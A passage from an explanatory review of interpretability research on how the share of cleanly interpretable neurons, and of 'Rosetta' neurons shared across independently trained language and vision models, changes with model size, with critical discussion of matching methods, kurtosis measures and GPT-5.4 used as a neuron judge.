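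Wider layers require more computation, so the researchers tried removing some of the connections to offset the extra neurons, but the loss got much worse. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) had more success with transformers in which most weights are zero. With a fixed number of nonzero weights, larger models were both more capable and easier to interpret. The paper measured interpretability by the size of the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do a given task, so this result doesn't show how many neurons were clean.

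### What the peak implies for real models

If the share of clean neurons falls as language models grow, the models may be past the peak, where most features already have a neuron and extra neurons have little left to isolate. The allocation model explains the fall in nearly the opposite way, with features always outnumbering neurons. We can't use the falling share to distinguish between these explanations unless we know how many features there are.

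In the toy networks, the loss levelled off around the peak, whereas the loss of language models keeps falling as they grow. This suggests that language models haven't reached the peak, but it isn't strong evidence, because larger language models also have more layers and attention heads, which could reduce the loss by themselves.

But if language models have fewer neurons than features, the toy experiment is a problem for the allocation model. Below the peak, features outnumbered neurons and the clean share rose with size. In the power-law version, a feature's frequency was proportional to its rank to the power −1.1, and all features had the same range of strengths, so $\beta$ should be about 1.1. With this value and the other settings of the earlier numerical example, the allocation model instead predicts that the share of neurons with a detectable feature falls by about two-thirds between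 16 and 512 neurons. Jermyn and colleagues describe the same peak in runs with equal frequencies and in runs with power-law frequencies.

I would be cautious about calling this a refutation.

The compressed input had 64 numbers at every network size, whereas in a transformer the neurons' input vector usually gets longer as the layer gets wider. The power-law runs also started with negative offsets, which favour clean neurons. In addition, $r$ isn't the isolation score. Still, these networks were trained and their features are known, so the result deserves some weight against a derivation that assumes how isolation is divided.

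### Limits set by data

The number of features a network learns can also depend on its training data. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, studied a "student" network that learns to imitate a "teacher" network from noisy examples. Each of the teacher's 100 neurons responds to its own direction in the input and counts as one feature. Some features affect the output more strongly than others. Below a critical width, the student can learn as many features as it has neurons. Above that width, extra neurons fit noise because the data contain too little information about the weaker features.

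If the effect of the feature with rank $i$ is proportional to $i^{-b}$, the critical width grows as $(n/d)^{1/(2b)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ the number of input dimensions. A feature's contribution to the squared error depends on the square of its effect, so $2b$ corresponds to $\beta$. The number of learnable features therefore grows as $(n/d)^{1/\beta}$, which has the same exponent as in the allocation model but with data per input dimension in place of neurons. The derivation isn't rigorous, but it agreed well with numerical experiments.

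The number of clean features could grow slowly because of scarce data rather than scarce neurons. Data can't be the whole explanation for the Pythia language models, one of the families that Dravid and colleagues examined. These models were all trained on the same number of tokens, so a limit that depended only on the amount of data wouldn't let the larger ones learn more features.

### Why wider networks keep rare features

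In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) asked which features a larger network adds when the data stay the same. Their artificial data came from a mixture of 32 regression tasks, some much more common than others. Each task depended on several features of decreasing strength, and no two tasks shared a feature. The network compressed a 1,024-dimensional input into $N$ numbers, and a separate linear decoder for each task used those numbers to make the prediction.

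They proved that the best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility,

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the frequency of task $k$ and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the strength of its feature $j$, measured as the variance it contributes to the target. Leaving out a feature adds exactly its utility to the loss, so the network does best by leaving out the lowest ones.

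Suppose a common task makes up 60% of the data and a rare one 10%, and each task has features of strengths 1, ¼ and ⅑. Multiplying strength by the task's share of the data gives the common task's features utilities of 0.6, 0.15 and 0.067, and the rare task's strongest feature a utility of 0.1. A network of width 2 represents only the common task's two strongest features. A network of width 3 also represents the rare task's strongest feature, which has a higher utility than the common task's third.

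Trained networks followed this rule closely. In a version with one feature per task, a network of width $N$ learned almost exactly the $N$ most common tasks. Longer training didn't help narrow networks catch up. Their loss stopped improving within 100,000 steps and didn't improve further when the researchers trained them for ten times as long.

The rule determines which features a network should end up with, but what the network learns about a rare task also has to last through the long gaps between that task's examples. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron and two tasks. Let $\theta$ be the angle by which the neuron has turned from the common task's direction towards the rare one's. When $\theta$ is small, each training step on the common task multiplies it by about $1 - 2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. After $G$ such steps, about $e^{-2\eta G}$ of the original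 angle is left. With $\eta = 0.01$, that is 14% after 100 steps and less than 0.01% after 500.

A wider network avoids this because a task changes the weights only to the extent that the network still makes errors on it. Once the network has enough capacity for the common tasks, their updates become small and stop overwriting what it has learned about rare tasks. A rare feature can then stay if its utility exceeds that of the least useful common feature the network would otherwise keep.

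To test this, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, so the task's overall frequency didn't change. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each of these batches but lost it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to keep improving.

These experiments can't show whether rare features get their own neurons, because the compressed layer is linear and nothing makes a feature line up with a single neuron. Individual neurons do matter in one small example, where a single neuron learned the common task, but each neuron specialised in one task when there were two. Unlike the main experiments, however, that example used a softmax gate, which distributes weight among the neurons and so treats them as separate units.

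### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues repeated the test with OLMo, an open family of language models. They trained versions with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted one of two artificial tasks. For both tasks, they assigned 100 randomly chosen tokens hidden values from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model had to predict whether the first of two tokens had the lower value. In the addition task, it had to predict the token whose value was the sum of the two, modulo 100. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs appeared in training, and they used the other half to test whether the model had learned the underlying structure.

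The frequency of the inserted tasks ranged from $7.8 \times 10^{-3}$ to $2.4 \times 10^{-8}$, or roughly from a thousand examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies. In the addition task, only the larger models went beyond memorising the training pairs, and only at the higher frequencies. Spacing also mattered, as in the artificial networks. The models learned less when the researchers inserted the same number of comparison examples in fewer, larger groups.

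The researchers then looked for the relevant features inside the models. For the comparison task, they found the hidden order of the tokens along a single direction in the vector $h$ after the first layer. When they replaced the value along this direction with the value from another example, the prediction changed as it should in 96% of cases. For addition, they counted periodic patterns, known as Fourier modes, in $h$ across all layers. Larger models acquired both kinds of feature faster.

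The researchers also examined individual neurons, rather than only a single direction in $h$, when they measured interference between updates in the first MLP layer. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text had an average cosine similarity of 0.10 with the direction that would improve the comparison task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was close to zero. However, the researchers selected the neurons with the largest gradients and didn't test what else those neurons responded to.

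So larger models keep more rare features, even when all sizes train on the same text. This supports one assumption behind a growing tail, that models don't run out of features to learn as they grow. It doesn't show that the number of features grows as fast as the number of neurons, which the allocation model also assumes. The results are also compatible with either outcome for a newly learned rare feature: it might get a neuron that represents only that feature, as in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, or it might be spread over many neurons and join the tail.

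### A simulation of the allocation model

Dravid and colleagues also used their simulated networks, which involved no training, to test the predicted polarization. For each network size, they created four times as many features as neurons and calculated each feature's isolation score from the theory. They gave every feature with a score above zero its own neuron. That neuron's activation combined the feature, a random mixture of other features and noise, in proportions that produced the required score. They built two networks this way and gave them the same 10,000 inputs, but used different random mixtures and noise in each.

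The mean isolation of matched neurons rose at close to the expected rate of $N^{(\beta-1)/\beta}$, and that of unmatched neurons fell at about the inverse rate. For $\beta = 2$, between the smallest network (1,024 neurons) and the largest (131,072), mean isolation rose roughly elevenfold for matched neurons and fell to about one-eleventh for unmatched neurons.

The researchers built the widening gap into the activations, so the agreement is limited evidence. The mixtures were also independent, which made mixed neurons unlikely to match, and this may not be true of trained networks.

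A more demanding test would train pairs of networks of increasing width on known features whose importance follows a power law, and calculate every isolation score directly before matching neurons between the networks in each pair. The set-up of Jermyn and colleagues already has known features and an adjustable number of neurons. It would need many more features, so that even the widest networks had fewer neurons than features, and a compressed input that grew with the layer.

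## Counting the neurons that independently trained models share

Nobody can calculate isolation scores for a real language model, so Dravid and colleagues count its Rosetta neurons, which closely match neurons in a separately trained model. Larger models have more Rosetta neurons, but the number grows much more slowly than the total number of neurons. Whether the same is true of isolated features depends on how reliably neurons that represent a single feature recur across models, and how rarely neurons that mix several features do.

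### Why a recurring neuron suggests an isolated feature

Training starts from random weights, and the order of the neurons in a layer has no meaning, so nothing links neuron 17 in one model to any particular neuron in another. If a neuron in each model is active on the same inputs, the most likely reason is that both networks learned from the data to represent the same property with a single neuron. Two models are much less likely to share a neuron that responds to a mixture of features, because features can be mixed in so many ways. If two networks each paired the same 10,000 minor features at random, they would have an average of only about 0.5 pairs in common.

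The inference depends on features being mixed at random. Suppose a neuron in each model mixes four independent features in equal parts. The correlation between the two neurons is 0.25 if they share one feature and 1 if they share all four, the same as for two neurons that respond only to the same single feature. Whole mixtures could recur if networks tend to combine features that don't occur together, as in *Toy Models of Superposition*. For example, Korean text and HTTP requests rarely appear in the same passage of any large text collection, so two language models could both combine them in one neuron.

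Correlation also depends mostly on the features that contribute most to a neuron's variance. If two neurons share a feature that supplies 90% of their variance and otherwise respond to different rare features, their correlation is 0.9. The shared feature has an isolation score of about 9 in each neuron, but someone reading all the inputs that activate either one would find several unrelated meanings.

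### Earlier searches for shared neurons

This question predates current language models. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tried to match neurons between separately trained networks, both individually and in groups. Some features appeared reliably in several networks and others did not. The networks also shared low-dimensional subspaces but used different basis vectors within them. Two networks can therefore represent the same information without matching neurons.

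Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) introduced the name "Rosetta neurons" in *Rosetta Neurons*, which compared eight vision models that differed in architecture and purpose, including some that generate images. They used a generator to produce 1,600 pictures and fed these to the other models. They kept a pair of units if each was among the other's five most correlated units. After merging near-duplicates, they typically had about 50 shared concepts, such as object parts, contours and colours. Some matched units may track context rather than the concept they are named for. For example, in a picture of a dog with no visible tongue, the "tongue" units of two models were both active where the tongue would normally be.

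For language models, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used especially favourable conditions: five copies of the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and gave each neuron $i$ an excess correlation,

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\right)$$

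where $M$ is the set of the other four models and $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$. The term $\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the same correlation after a random rotation of the activations in each layer of $m$. An exact rotation preserves the information in a layer but replaces its neurons with arbitrary combinations of them. A neuron therefore scores high only if single neurons elsewhere match it much better than arbitrary combinations do.

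Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they noted that there is no principled threshold. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold. Many had simple descriptions. Some were active for one particular word, others when the previous token contained a comma or at certain positions in the text, and others for a part of speech or a topic. Eighteen of the 26 letters of the alphabet had a universal neuron that responded most to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. A neuron with a good match in one model usually had a good match in all four, which suggests that recurring is a property of the neuron rather than of one pair of models.

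The share of universal neurons was 1.26% in Pythia-160M but 4.16% in GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that universal neurons might become less common in larger models, but left the question open. The absolute numbers fit less well with the later finding of steady growth. GPT2-small and Pythia-160M each have 36,864 neurons, but about 1,530 are universal in GPT2-small and only about 460 in Pythia-160M. GPT2-small also has more universal neurons than the larger GPT2-medium. In these three models, the model family made a bigger difference than size. One possible reason is that GPT2-small has more near-duplicate neurons, and every copy counts towards the total.

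Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the measurement on five GPT-2 Small models, using 5 million tokens. Three quarters of the way through training, 11.3%, 5.7% and 2.4% of neurons were universal at thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, respectively. At 0.5, the share had been 4.7% a quarter of the way through. A percentage of shared neurons is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold, and training time can affect it as well as model size.

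The same researchers tested whether universal neurons affect the model's predictions by setting their outputs to zero. Predictions changed substantially, and changed most when the neurons were in the first layer. Removing all the other neurons reportedly changed predictions very little. That would fit the allocation model, in which the isolated features are the important ones. But it would be very surprising if removing about 94% of a model's MLP neurons had so little effect, so the result needs to be replicated before it can count as strong evidence.

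### How Dravid and colleagues match neurons

Dravid and colleagues compare models from different families, which is harder than matching copies of one architecture. These models often cut text into different tokens, so a neuron in one model may have two activations where a neuron in another has one. The researchers keep only the token boundaries that both models share. Suppose one model divides "neural networks" into "neural", " net" and "works", and the other into "neur", "al" and " networks". The only shared boundary inside the phrase comes after "neural", which leaves two spans. The researchers then average each neuron's activations over the tokens in each span. A neuron that responds only to the fragment "al" becomes harder to match, because the averaging dilutes its response.

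The next step is to compute the Pearson correlation between neurons of the two models over about 10 million tokens:

$$\rho_{uv} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(m^u, m^v)}{\sigma_u \sigma_v}$$

Here $m^u$ and $m^v$ are the two neurons' activations across all the aligned spans, and $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ are their standard deviations. Multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation. Two neurons count as a match if each has its highest correlation with the other.

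This invented example has three neurons in each model:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

A1 and B1 match. A2 also has its highest correlation with B1, at 0.85, but B1 correlates more strongly with A1, so A2 has no match. A3 and B3 match even though their correlation is only 0.22, because neither has a higher correlation with any other neuron in the other model. The rule can therefore match weakly correlated neurons, but it avoids the arbitrary threshold that strongly affected the earlier percentages.

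For images, the aligned positions are patches. If two models divide pictures into grids of different sizes, the researchers resample one grid to fit the other. As in the 2023 work, they match image generators with models that only analyse images. The earlier method had failed with diffusion models, which usually turn noise into a picture over many steps. The new study uses diffusion models that need only one step.

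### How the number of matches grows

The language models come from the Pythia, OPT, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. Dravid and colleagues matched models of similar size with each other, and then repeated this at larger sizes:

| Families matched | Parameters, smallest to largest | Number of sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia and OPT | about 0.1 to 13 billion | 6 |
| OPT and Qwen2.5 | about 1.3 to 32 billion | 5 |
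| Pythia and GPT-2 | about 0.1 to 1.5 billion | 3 |
| Pythia, OPT and GPT-2 | about 0.1 to 1.5 billion | 3 |
| Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 | about 1.3 to 14 billion | 4 |

The vision models range from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio analyse images, and three families of diffusion model generate them. These models again form five combinations, each with three or five sizes.

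In both language and vision, the number of Rosetta neurons grows as a power law in the total number of neurons, with exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7. The fits account for nearly all the variation in the counts ($R^2$ of around 0.99). The allocation model predicts this kind of growth but not the exponent.

Suppose the exponent is 0.6 and one model has fifty times as many neurons as another. It then has $50^{0.6}$, or about ten times, as many matches. Its share of matched neurons is ten fiftieths, or about a fifth, of the smaller model's share. If the smaller model had 40,000 neurons and 1,000 matches, the larger would have 2 million neurons and about 10,500 matches, and the share would fall from 2.5% to 0.5%. The exact exponent matters over such a range:

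| Exponent | Matches with 50 times the neurons | Share of neurons matched, relative to the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 times as many | 14% |
| 0.6 | 10 times as many | 21% |
| 0.7 | 15 times as many | 31% |

The high $R^2$ is weaker evidence for a power law than it appears, because each curve has only three to six points. A power law has two adjustable parameters, so it can closely fit almost any smooth increase across three sizes. For example, if the sizes were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and the exponent fell from 0.7 between the first two to 0.5 between the last two, a single power law with an exponent of 0.6 would still fit with an $R^2$ of 0.99, even though growth was slowing. The curves also aren't independent, since OPT models appear in four of the five language combinations and Pythia models in a different set of four.

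Among the vision models, the three smaller generators are from the Pixel Mean Flow family, but the 1.6-billion-parameter generator is a Sana model and the 4-billion-parameter one is a Flux model. Any curve that extends to the larger sizes therefore reflects changes in family as well as size. If these families differ as much as GPT2-small and Pythia-160M did, the change in family could shift the curve up or down.

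The main result is still fairly secure, because it doesn't require an exact power law. Pythia-12B has twenty times as many neurons as Pythia-160M. A constant share of matched neurons would mean twenty times as many matches, but an exponent of 0.6 implies only about six times as many. Any irregularities missed with only six data points wouldn't explain that difference. Extrapolating to models well beyond 30 billion parameters is much riskier.

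### Could the method itself produce the trend?

A larger model has more candidates for every match, so the matching procedure alone might produce some of the growth. Dravid and colleagues first ran the procedure on untrained networks of different sizes and concluded that architecture, starting weights and the number of candidates don't explain the trend.

They also kept the trained models but scrambled the order of the text positions for one model in each pair. Each neuron kept the same set of activations, but these no longer lined up with its potential partner's activations on the same text. The number of matches fell to between roughly 20 and 100 and showed no systematic growth with size. If the correlations between two models were unrelated random numbers, about half of all neurons would have a mutual nearest neighbour by chance, so the number of matches would grow in proportion to size.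 Real activations behave differently even when scrambled, perhaps because a few neurons with extreme values become the nearest neighbour of very many others.

The researchers tested a looser rule, which accepts a pair if each neuron is among the other's $k$ nearest, on one combination in each modality (Pythia with OPT, and diffusion models with OpenCLIP). This rule produced more matches, and the exponents stayed within a narrow range below 1.

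The amount of data matters more for individual matches. For Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, the set of matched neurons became steadily more stable as the researchers increased the sample from a thousand to 100 million tokens. They chose 10 million as a compromise between stability and computing time, since matching two models of about 30 billion parameters took eight GPUs around a day. They ran this test at only one model size. Larger models learn rarer features, and a feature that occurs once in a million tokens appears only about ten times in the sample. If neurons for such features are harder to match reliably, a fixed sample would miss more of them in larger models and make the exponent too low.

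In vision, the count levelled off by 50,000 images. To check whether using generated images affects the matches, the researchers matched OpenCLIP with DINOv2 once on real images and once on generated ones. The generated images produced about 93% as many matches, and the overlap between the two sets (shared matches divided by all matches found in either set) was roughly 0.8, so generated images recover about 86% of the matches that real images find.

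Together, these checks show that the matches reflect a shared response to the input. They can't show that each matched neuron represents a single feature, because neurons that respond to the same mixture of features in both models would also pass. None of the checks rotates the activations, as Gurnee and colleagues did. Comparing the matches with those found after rotation would help to show how many depend on single neurons, and whether that proportion changes with model size.

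### A family without the trend

When Dravid and colleagues matched DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with diffusion models in the same way, the number of Rosetta neurons didn't rise steadily with model size. DINOv3's training adds constraints that push intermediate representations to keep statistics from earlier in training, and the researchers suspect that these constraints change how features are distributed among neurons.

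The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and didn't test it. Training the same model at several sizes with and without the constraints would show whether it is right. Until then, it's unclear how many other changes to training would also break the trend. Jermyn and colleagues found in toy networks that changing only the learning rate could greatly change the number of clean neurons without changing the loss. If large models are similarly sensitive, the growth of Rosetta neurons would depend on common training methods, and new methods could remove it.

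### Clean neurons that matching misses

A clean neuron can go unmatched, for example because its own model contains duplicates of it. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons in GPT2-medium that responded to the marker at the beginning of a text. If another model had five such neurons, mutual matching could pair at most five of the 105, leaving at least 100 unmatched. A count of mutual matches is therefore closer to a count of features than to a count of clean neurons, which could affect the trend if larger models have more duplicates. But apparent duplicates aren't always clean. Very few in the GPT-2 models had nearly identical weights, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they may respond alike to a common feature while each also responds to different rare ones.

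Two models can also divide the same subject differently. One might have a neuron for program code in general, while the other has separate neurons for Python and JavaScript. By a reasonable standard, each of the three neurons would isolate a single feature, yet at most one neuron in the second model could match the neuron in the first.

Counting shared neurons can miss clean neurons for rare features, because two models may not isolate the same ones, and this problem could grow with model size. Suppose two small models each have clean neurons for the same 1,000 common features and for 500 rare ones, drawn at random from 100,000 candidates. They would share only two or three of the rare ones, so about 1,000 of each model's 1,500 clean neurons would match. If two larger models each isolated the same 1,000 common features and 10,000 rare ones, they would share about 1,000 of the rare ones, giving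 2,000 matches among each model's 11,000 clean neurons. The number of clean neurons would rise more than sevenfold, while the number of matches would only double. Real models presumably share more rare features than this, since some are more useful than others, but the number of matches would still understate the growth in clean neurons.

EleutherAI, a research group, found evidence of this kind of disagreement when it trained two sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order, but with different random starting weights. Only about 53% of the features had a close counterpart in the other autoencoder, yet many of the rest were interpretable. Larger autoencoders shared a smaller fraction of their features. The comparison with ordinary MLP neurons is only an analogy, because autoencoder training explicitly favours rarely active features and MLP training does not. Still, the same kind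 of disagreement could explain why the share of Rosetta neurons falls as models grow, even if many of the unshared neurons remain interpretable.

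## How selective shared and unshared neurons become with size

Dravid and colleagues tested their prediction of polarization by estimating how selective Rosetta neurons and unmatched neurons are, which can't be learned from counting Rosetta neurons. They used one indirect measure for language models and another for vision models. On both, Rosetta neurons became more selective on average as models grew, and unmatched neurons became less selective. However, neither measure captures every kind of neuron that cleanly represents a feature, and the matching procedure could itself produce part of the widening gap.

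### Measuring a neuron's effect on the vocabulary

For language models, the researchers examined how a neuron affects the prediction rather than what activates it. An active neuron adds a multiple of its output weights, one column of the second MLP matrix, to the token's vector $h$. At the end, the model uses an output matrix to compare $h$ with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. The cosine similarity between a neuron's output weights and a token's vector therefore indicates how strongly the neuron directly raises or lowers that token's probability.

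This gives one similarity per token, or tens of thousands per neuron. The measure of selectivity is their excess kurtosis,

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

where $\mu$ is the mean similarity and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Subtracting 3 gives a bell curve a value of zero. Because of the fourth power, a few tokens far from the mean can produce a high value.

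Here are some invented neurons in a model with 50,000 tokens. The similarities follow a bell curve, except for the tokens that the neuron raises or lowers, which lie exactly ten of that curve's standard deviations from its centre:

| Neuron | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Shifts no tokens | 0 |
| Raises 50 tokens, all of them years | 7.7 |
| Raises 50 tokens from five unrelated topics | 7.7 |
| Raises a single token | 0.2 |
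| Raises half the vocabulary and lowers the other half | −2.0 |

The second and third neurons have the same kurtosis because the formula does not measure whether the affected tokens are related. The last two neurons have simple functions but low kurtosis. High kurtosis means that a neuron strongly affects a small part of the vocabulary, which is only indirect evidence that it represents one feature.

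Gurnee and colleagues used this measure in GPT-2 and found several of these kinds of neurons. One raised the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Another lowered the probability of tokens containing an open parenthesis, which also gives a high kurtosis. A third raised the probability of tokens that begin with a space and lowered the probability of those that don't. It had a large effect on most of the vocabulary, so they identified neurons of this type by high variance rather than high kurtosis.

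Dravid and colleagues cite *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) as support for reading high kurtosis as a sign of monosemanticity. Avrahamy and colleagues compared neurons that Hong and colleagues had linked to single concepts in 2025 with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. This check is partly circular, because the concept neurons stood out for the coherent sets of tokens they promote, but not entirely, because disabling them also made the models worse at producing knowledge about those concepts.

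### The trend in language models

For Pythia, Dravid and colleagues used the matches with OPT at all six model sizes. The mean kurtosis of matched neurons rose with model size, while the mean for unmatched neurons fell and stayed near zero. In OPT and Qwen2.5, the mean also rose for matched neurons and was near zero for the rest.

Since the unmatched neurons were already close to zero, nearly all of the widening came from the matched ones. The mean is a risky summary here because kurtosis can be enormous. A neuron that affected only one token in 50,000 would have a kurtosis of nearly 50,000. If 10 of 1,000 matched neurons had a kurtosis of 500, they would add 5 to the mean even if the other 990 hadn't changed. The allocation model predicts that a few extremely clean neurons produce most of the increase in mean isolation, so the mean could rise while the typical Rosetta neuron hardly improves.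 The median would be a better measure of the typical neuron's improvement.

Depth also affects kurtosis. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that strongly promote a few tokens become increasingly common after about the middle of GPT2-medium, and they found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If larger models had a greater share of their Rosetta neurons in late layers, their mean kurtosis would rise without any change in the neurons of a given layer. But Dravid and colleagues found no consistent shift in depth, and in Pythia-6.9B the matched neurons were concentrated in early layers, which should lower the mean. Depth therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole trend, but comparing matched and unmatched neurons within each layer would show whether it does.

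A mean near zero for unmatched neurons is harder to interpret, because output weights that point in a random direction also give a kurtosis near zero, as do the neurons of an untrained model. But Avrahamy and colleagues followed OLMo-2-7B through training on 4 trillion tokens and found that the median kurtosis over all neurons rose sharply early on, most of all in the middle and final layers. If only a small share of neurons have a match, as in the models Dravid and colleagues studied, the median neuron is unmatched. Some unmatched neurons therefore probably acquire specific effects on the vocabulary, though much weaker than those of the best Rosetta neurons.

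### Functions that don't show up in the vocabulary

Output weights don't directly show what activates a neuron. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons that each respond to one particular word are mostly in the first two layers. These neurons can pass information to later layers without favouring any particular next token, so a neuron with a clear trigger can have a kurtosis near zero.

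Some neurons have a clear function that involves no specific tokens. In the last layer of GPT2-medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with unusually large weights whose direct effect varies less across the vocabulary than that of any other neuron in the model. Its output weights are nearly at right angles to the token vectors. When they raised its activation, $h$ became much longer. Because the model rescales $h$ before predicting, this shrank everything else in $h$. The prediction became less certain, but the order of the likely tokens mostly stayed the same. Other neurons can switch off an attention head by directing its attention to the first token of the text, which usually contributes very little to the head's output.

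Gurnee and colleagues also measured kurtosis on the input side, using neurons' responses to text. Before the nonlinear function, the values of universal neurons had high kurtosis and were strongly skewed. They were usually negative, with occasional large positive values, as one would expect of a neuron that detects a single rare feature. The values of other neurons usually resembled a bell curve. The comparison controlled for layer, which avoids the problem of depth. But it covered only three small models, so it doesn't show how the difference between the groups changes with size.

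There is also direct evidence that ordinary neurons combine several concepts. Avrahamy and colleagues searched near a neuron's weights for directions with high vocabulary kurtosis, excluding the tokens responsible after each search and then repeating it. They applied this method to 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. When they removed one such direction from a neuron's input weights, the neuron's response to the associated inputs dropped towards zero, while its response to other inputs barely changed. So a neuron can have low overall kurtosis because it mixes several concentrated effects. However, the method extracts 50 directions from every neuron regardless of how mixed it is, so it can't show how many neurons are polysemantic.

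### GPT-5.4 as a judge of vision neurons

Vision models have no vocabulary to compare neurons with, so Dravid and colleagues had GPT-5.4 examine the images that activated each neuron most strongly. At each of five sizes of OpenCLIP, they ranked 50,000 generated images by a neuron's average activation over the whole image and took the top 20. GPT-5.4 saw each image with a map of where the neuron was active, and decided whether a single visual feature explained all 20 responses. They tested five sets of 100 matched neurons and five sets of 100 unmatched neurons at each size, for a total of 5,000 neurons.

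The share of neurons that GPT-5.4 judged monosemantic rose with model size among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones. With 500 neurons in each group at each size, the sampling error in each share is at most about plus or minus 4 percentage points. The same opposing trends appeared in DINOv2 and in diffusion models, each at three sizes. The DINOv2 and diffusion results aren't independent, because the matched neurons in one family are the partners of those in the other.

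The judging was lenient because the instructions let GPT-5.4 count a texture, an abstract concept or even a hard-to-name pattern as one feature. When the researchers varied the number of images it saw from 2 to 50, more images led to fewer monosemantic verdicts, but the gap between matched and unmatched neurons remained stable. The gap is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages. Dravid and colleagues say that judgments from both of their measures depend on the inputs, the procedure and how finely one divides meanings. They present the results as relative trends between populations, not as a solution to defining monosemanticity.

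To test its reliability as a judge, GPT-5.4 had to predict which new images would activate a neuron. The test used five sets of 100 random neurons from the smallest OpenCLIP model. For each neuron, GPT-5.4 saw the top 20 images, then ten new ones without activation maps. Five of these were the next in the ranking, and five came from the bottom half.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
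| Accuracy | 79% | 50% |
| Share of chosen images that were activating (precision) | 87% | 50% |
| Share of activating images chosen (recall) | 70% | 50% |

GPT-5.4 typically found three or four of the five activating images and made about one wrong choice for every two neurons. This shows that it can recognise what a neuron's strongest images have in common, but not that its verdicts on monosemanticity are right. If a neuron responded to both dogs and clocks, and both appeared among the 20 images, a good judge would choose new images of both and score well even though the neuron was polysemantic. Comparing the verdicts with people's would test them more directly.

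The top 20 of 50,000 images also leave out nearly everything a neuron does at lower activations. Work by Avrahamy and colleagues suggests that, in language models, an explanation that fits a neuron's strongest responses can fit its more moderate ones less well. For 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, they compared descriptions derived from the weights with a separate system's descriptions, which were based on the strongest activations. On inputs ranked 100th to 500th by activation, an AI judge preferred the weight-based descriptions in 63% to 69% of comparisons, the largest margin in any of their tests against that system.

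Ranking images by average activation also underweights small objects. If a neuron's activation is 10 on one of an image's 200 patches and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.05, so that image ranks below one that activates the neuron at 0.1 everywhere. A neuron that cleanly detects a small object might look mixed because its clearest examples never reach the top 20.

### Could stricter matching explain the widening gap?

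The matched group changes as models grow because it becomes a smaller share of all neurons. In the earlier example with an exponent of 0.6, the share falls from 2.5% to 0.5%. Suppose purity follows the same bell curve in both models and matching picks the purest neurons. Matched neurons would then average 2.3 standard deviations above the overall mean purity in the smaller model and 2.9 in the larger one, even though neurons in general were no purer.

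A larger model has more candidates for each match, so matching may be more selective, even though real matching doesn't rank neurons by purity. This could account for some of the rise in purity among matched neurons, but not for the decline among unmatched ones, whose mean purity would rise very slightly in the example. The decline in vision models is therefore better evidence of polarization than the rise, although diverging averages can't establish that neurons form two distinct groups.

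But the set of images could contribute to that decline. The researchers generated the images from the 1,000 ImageNet categories, whereas OpenCLIP was trained on a much wider range of pictures. If a larger model has a neuron for handwritten receipts and the set has no receipts, the neuron's top 20 images will be unrelated pictures that activate it only weakly. GPT-5.4 would label the neuron polysemantic. The neuron would also be unlikely to have a match, so it would end up in the unmatched group. A broader set of real images would show how common this is.

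### A shift towards code and mathematics

Dravid and colleagues also examined which kinds of text activate Rosetta neurons. If larger models can isolate less important features, as the allocation model predicts, more of their shared neurons should respond to specialised material. For every Rosetta neuron at each Pythia size, they found the 20 passages that activated it most in a held-out part of the Pile, the text collection on which Pythia trained. They divided a category's share of these passages by its share of all tokens:

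| Category | Share of tokens | Trend with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 12.0% | rises |
| Mathematics | 3.2% | rises |
| General prose | 34.3% | falls |
| Conversation | 4.2% | falls |

A fifth category, formal and scientific text, makes up the remaining 46.4%. A ratio of 1 means that a category's share of the top passages equals its overall share. If 24% of the top passages were code, for example, code's ratio would be 2.

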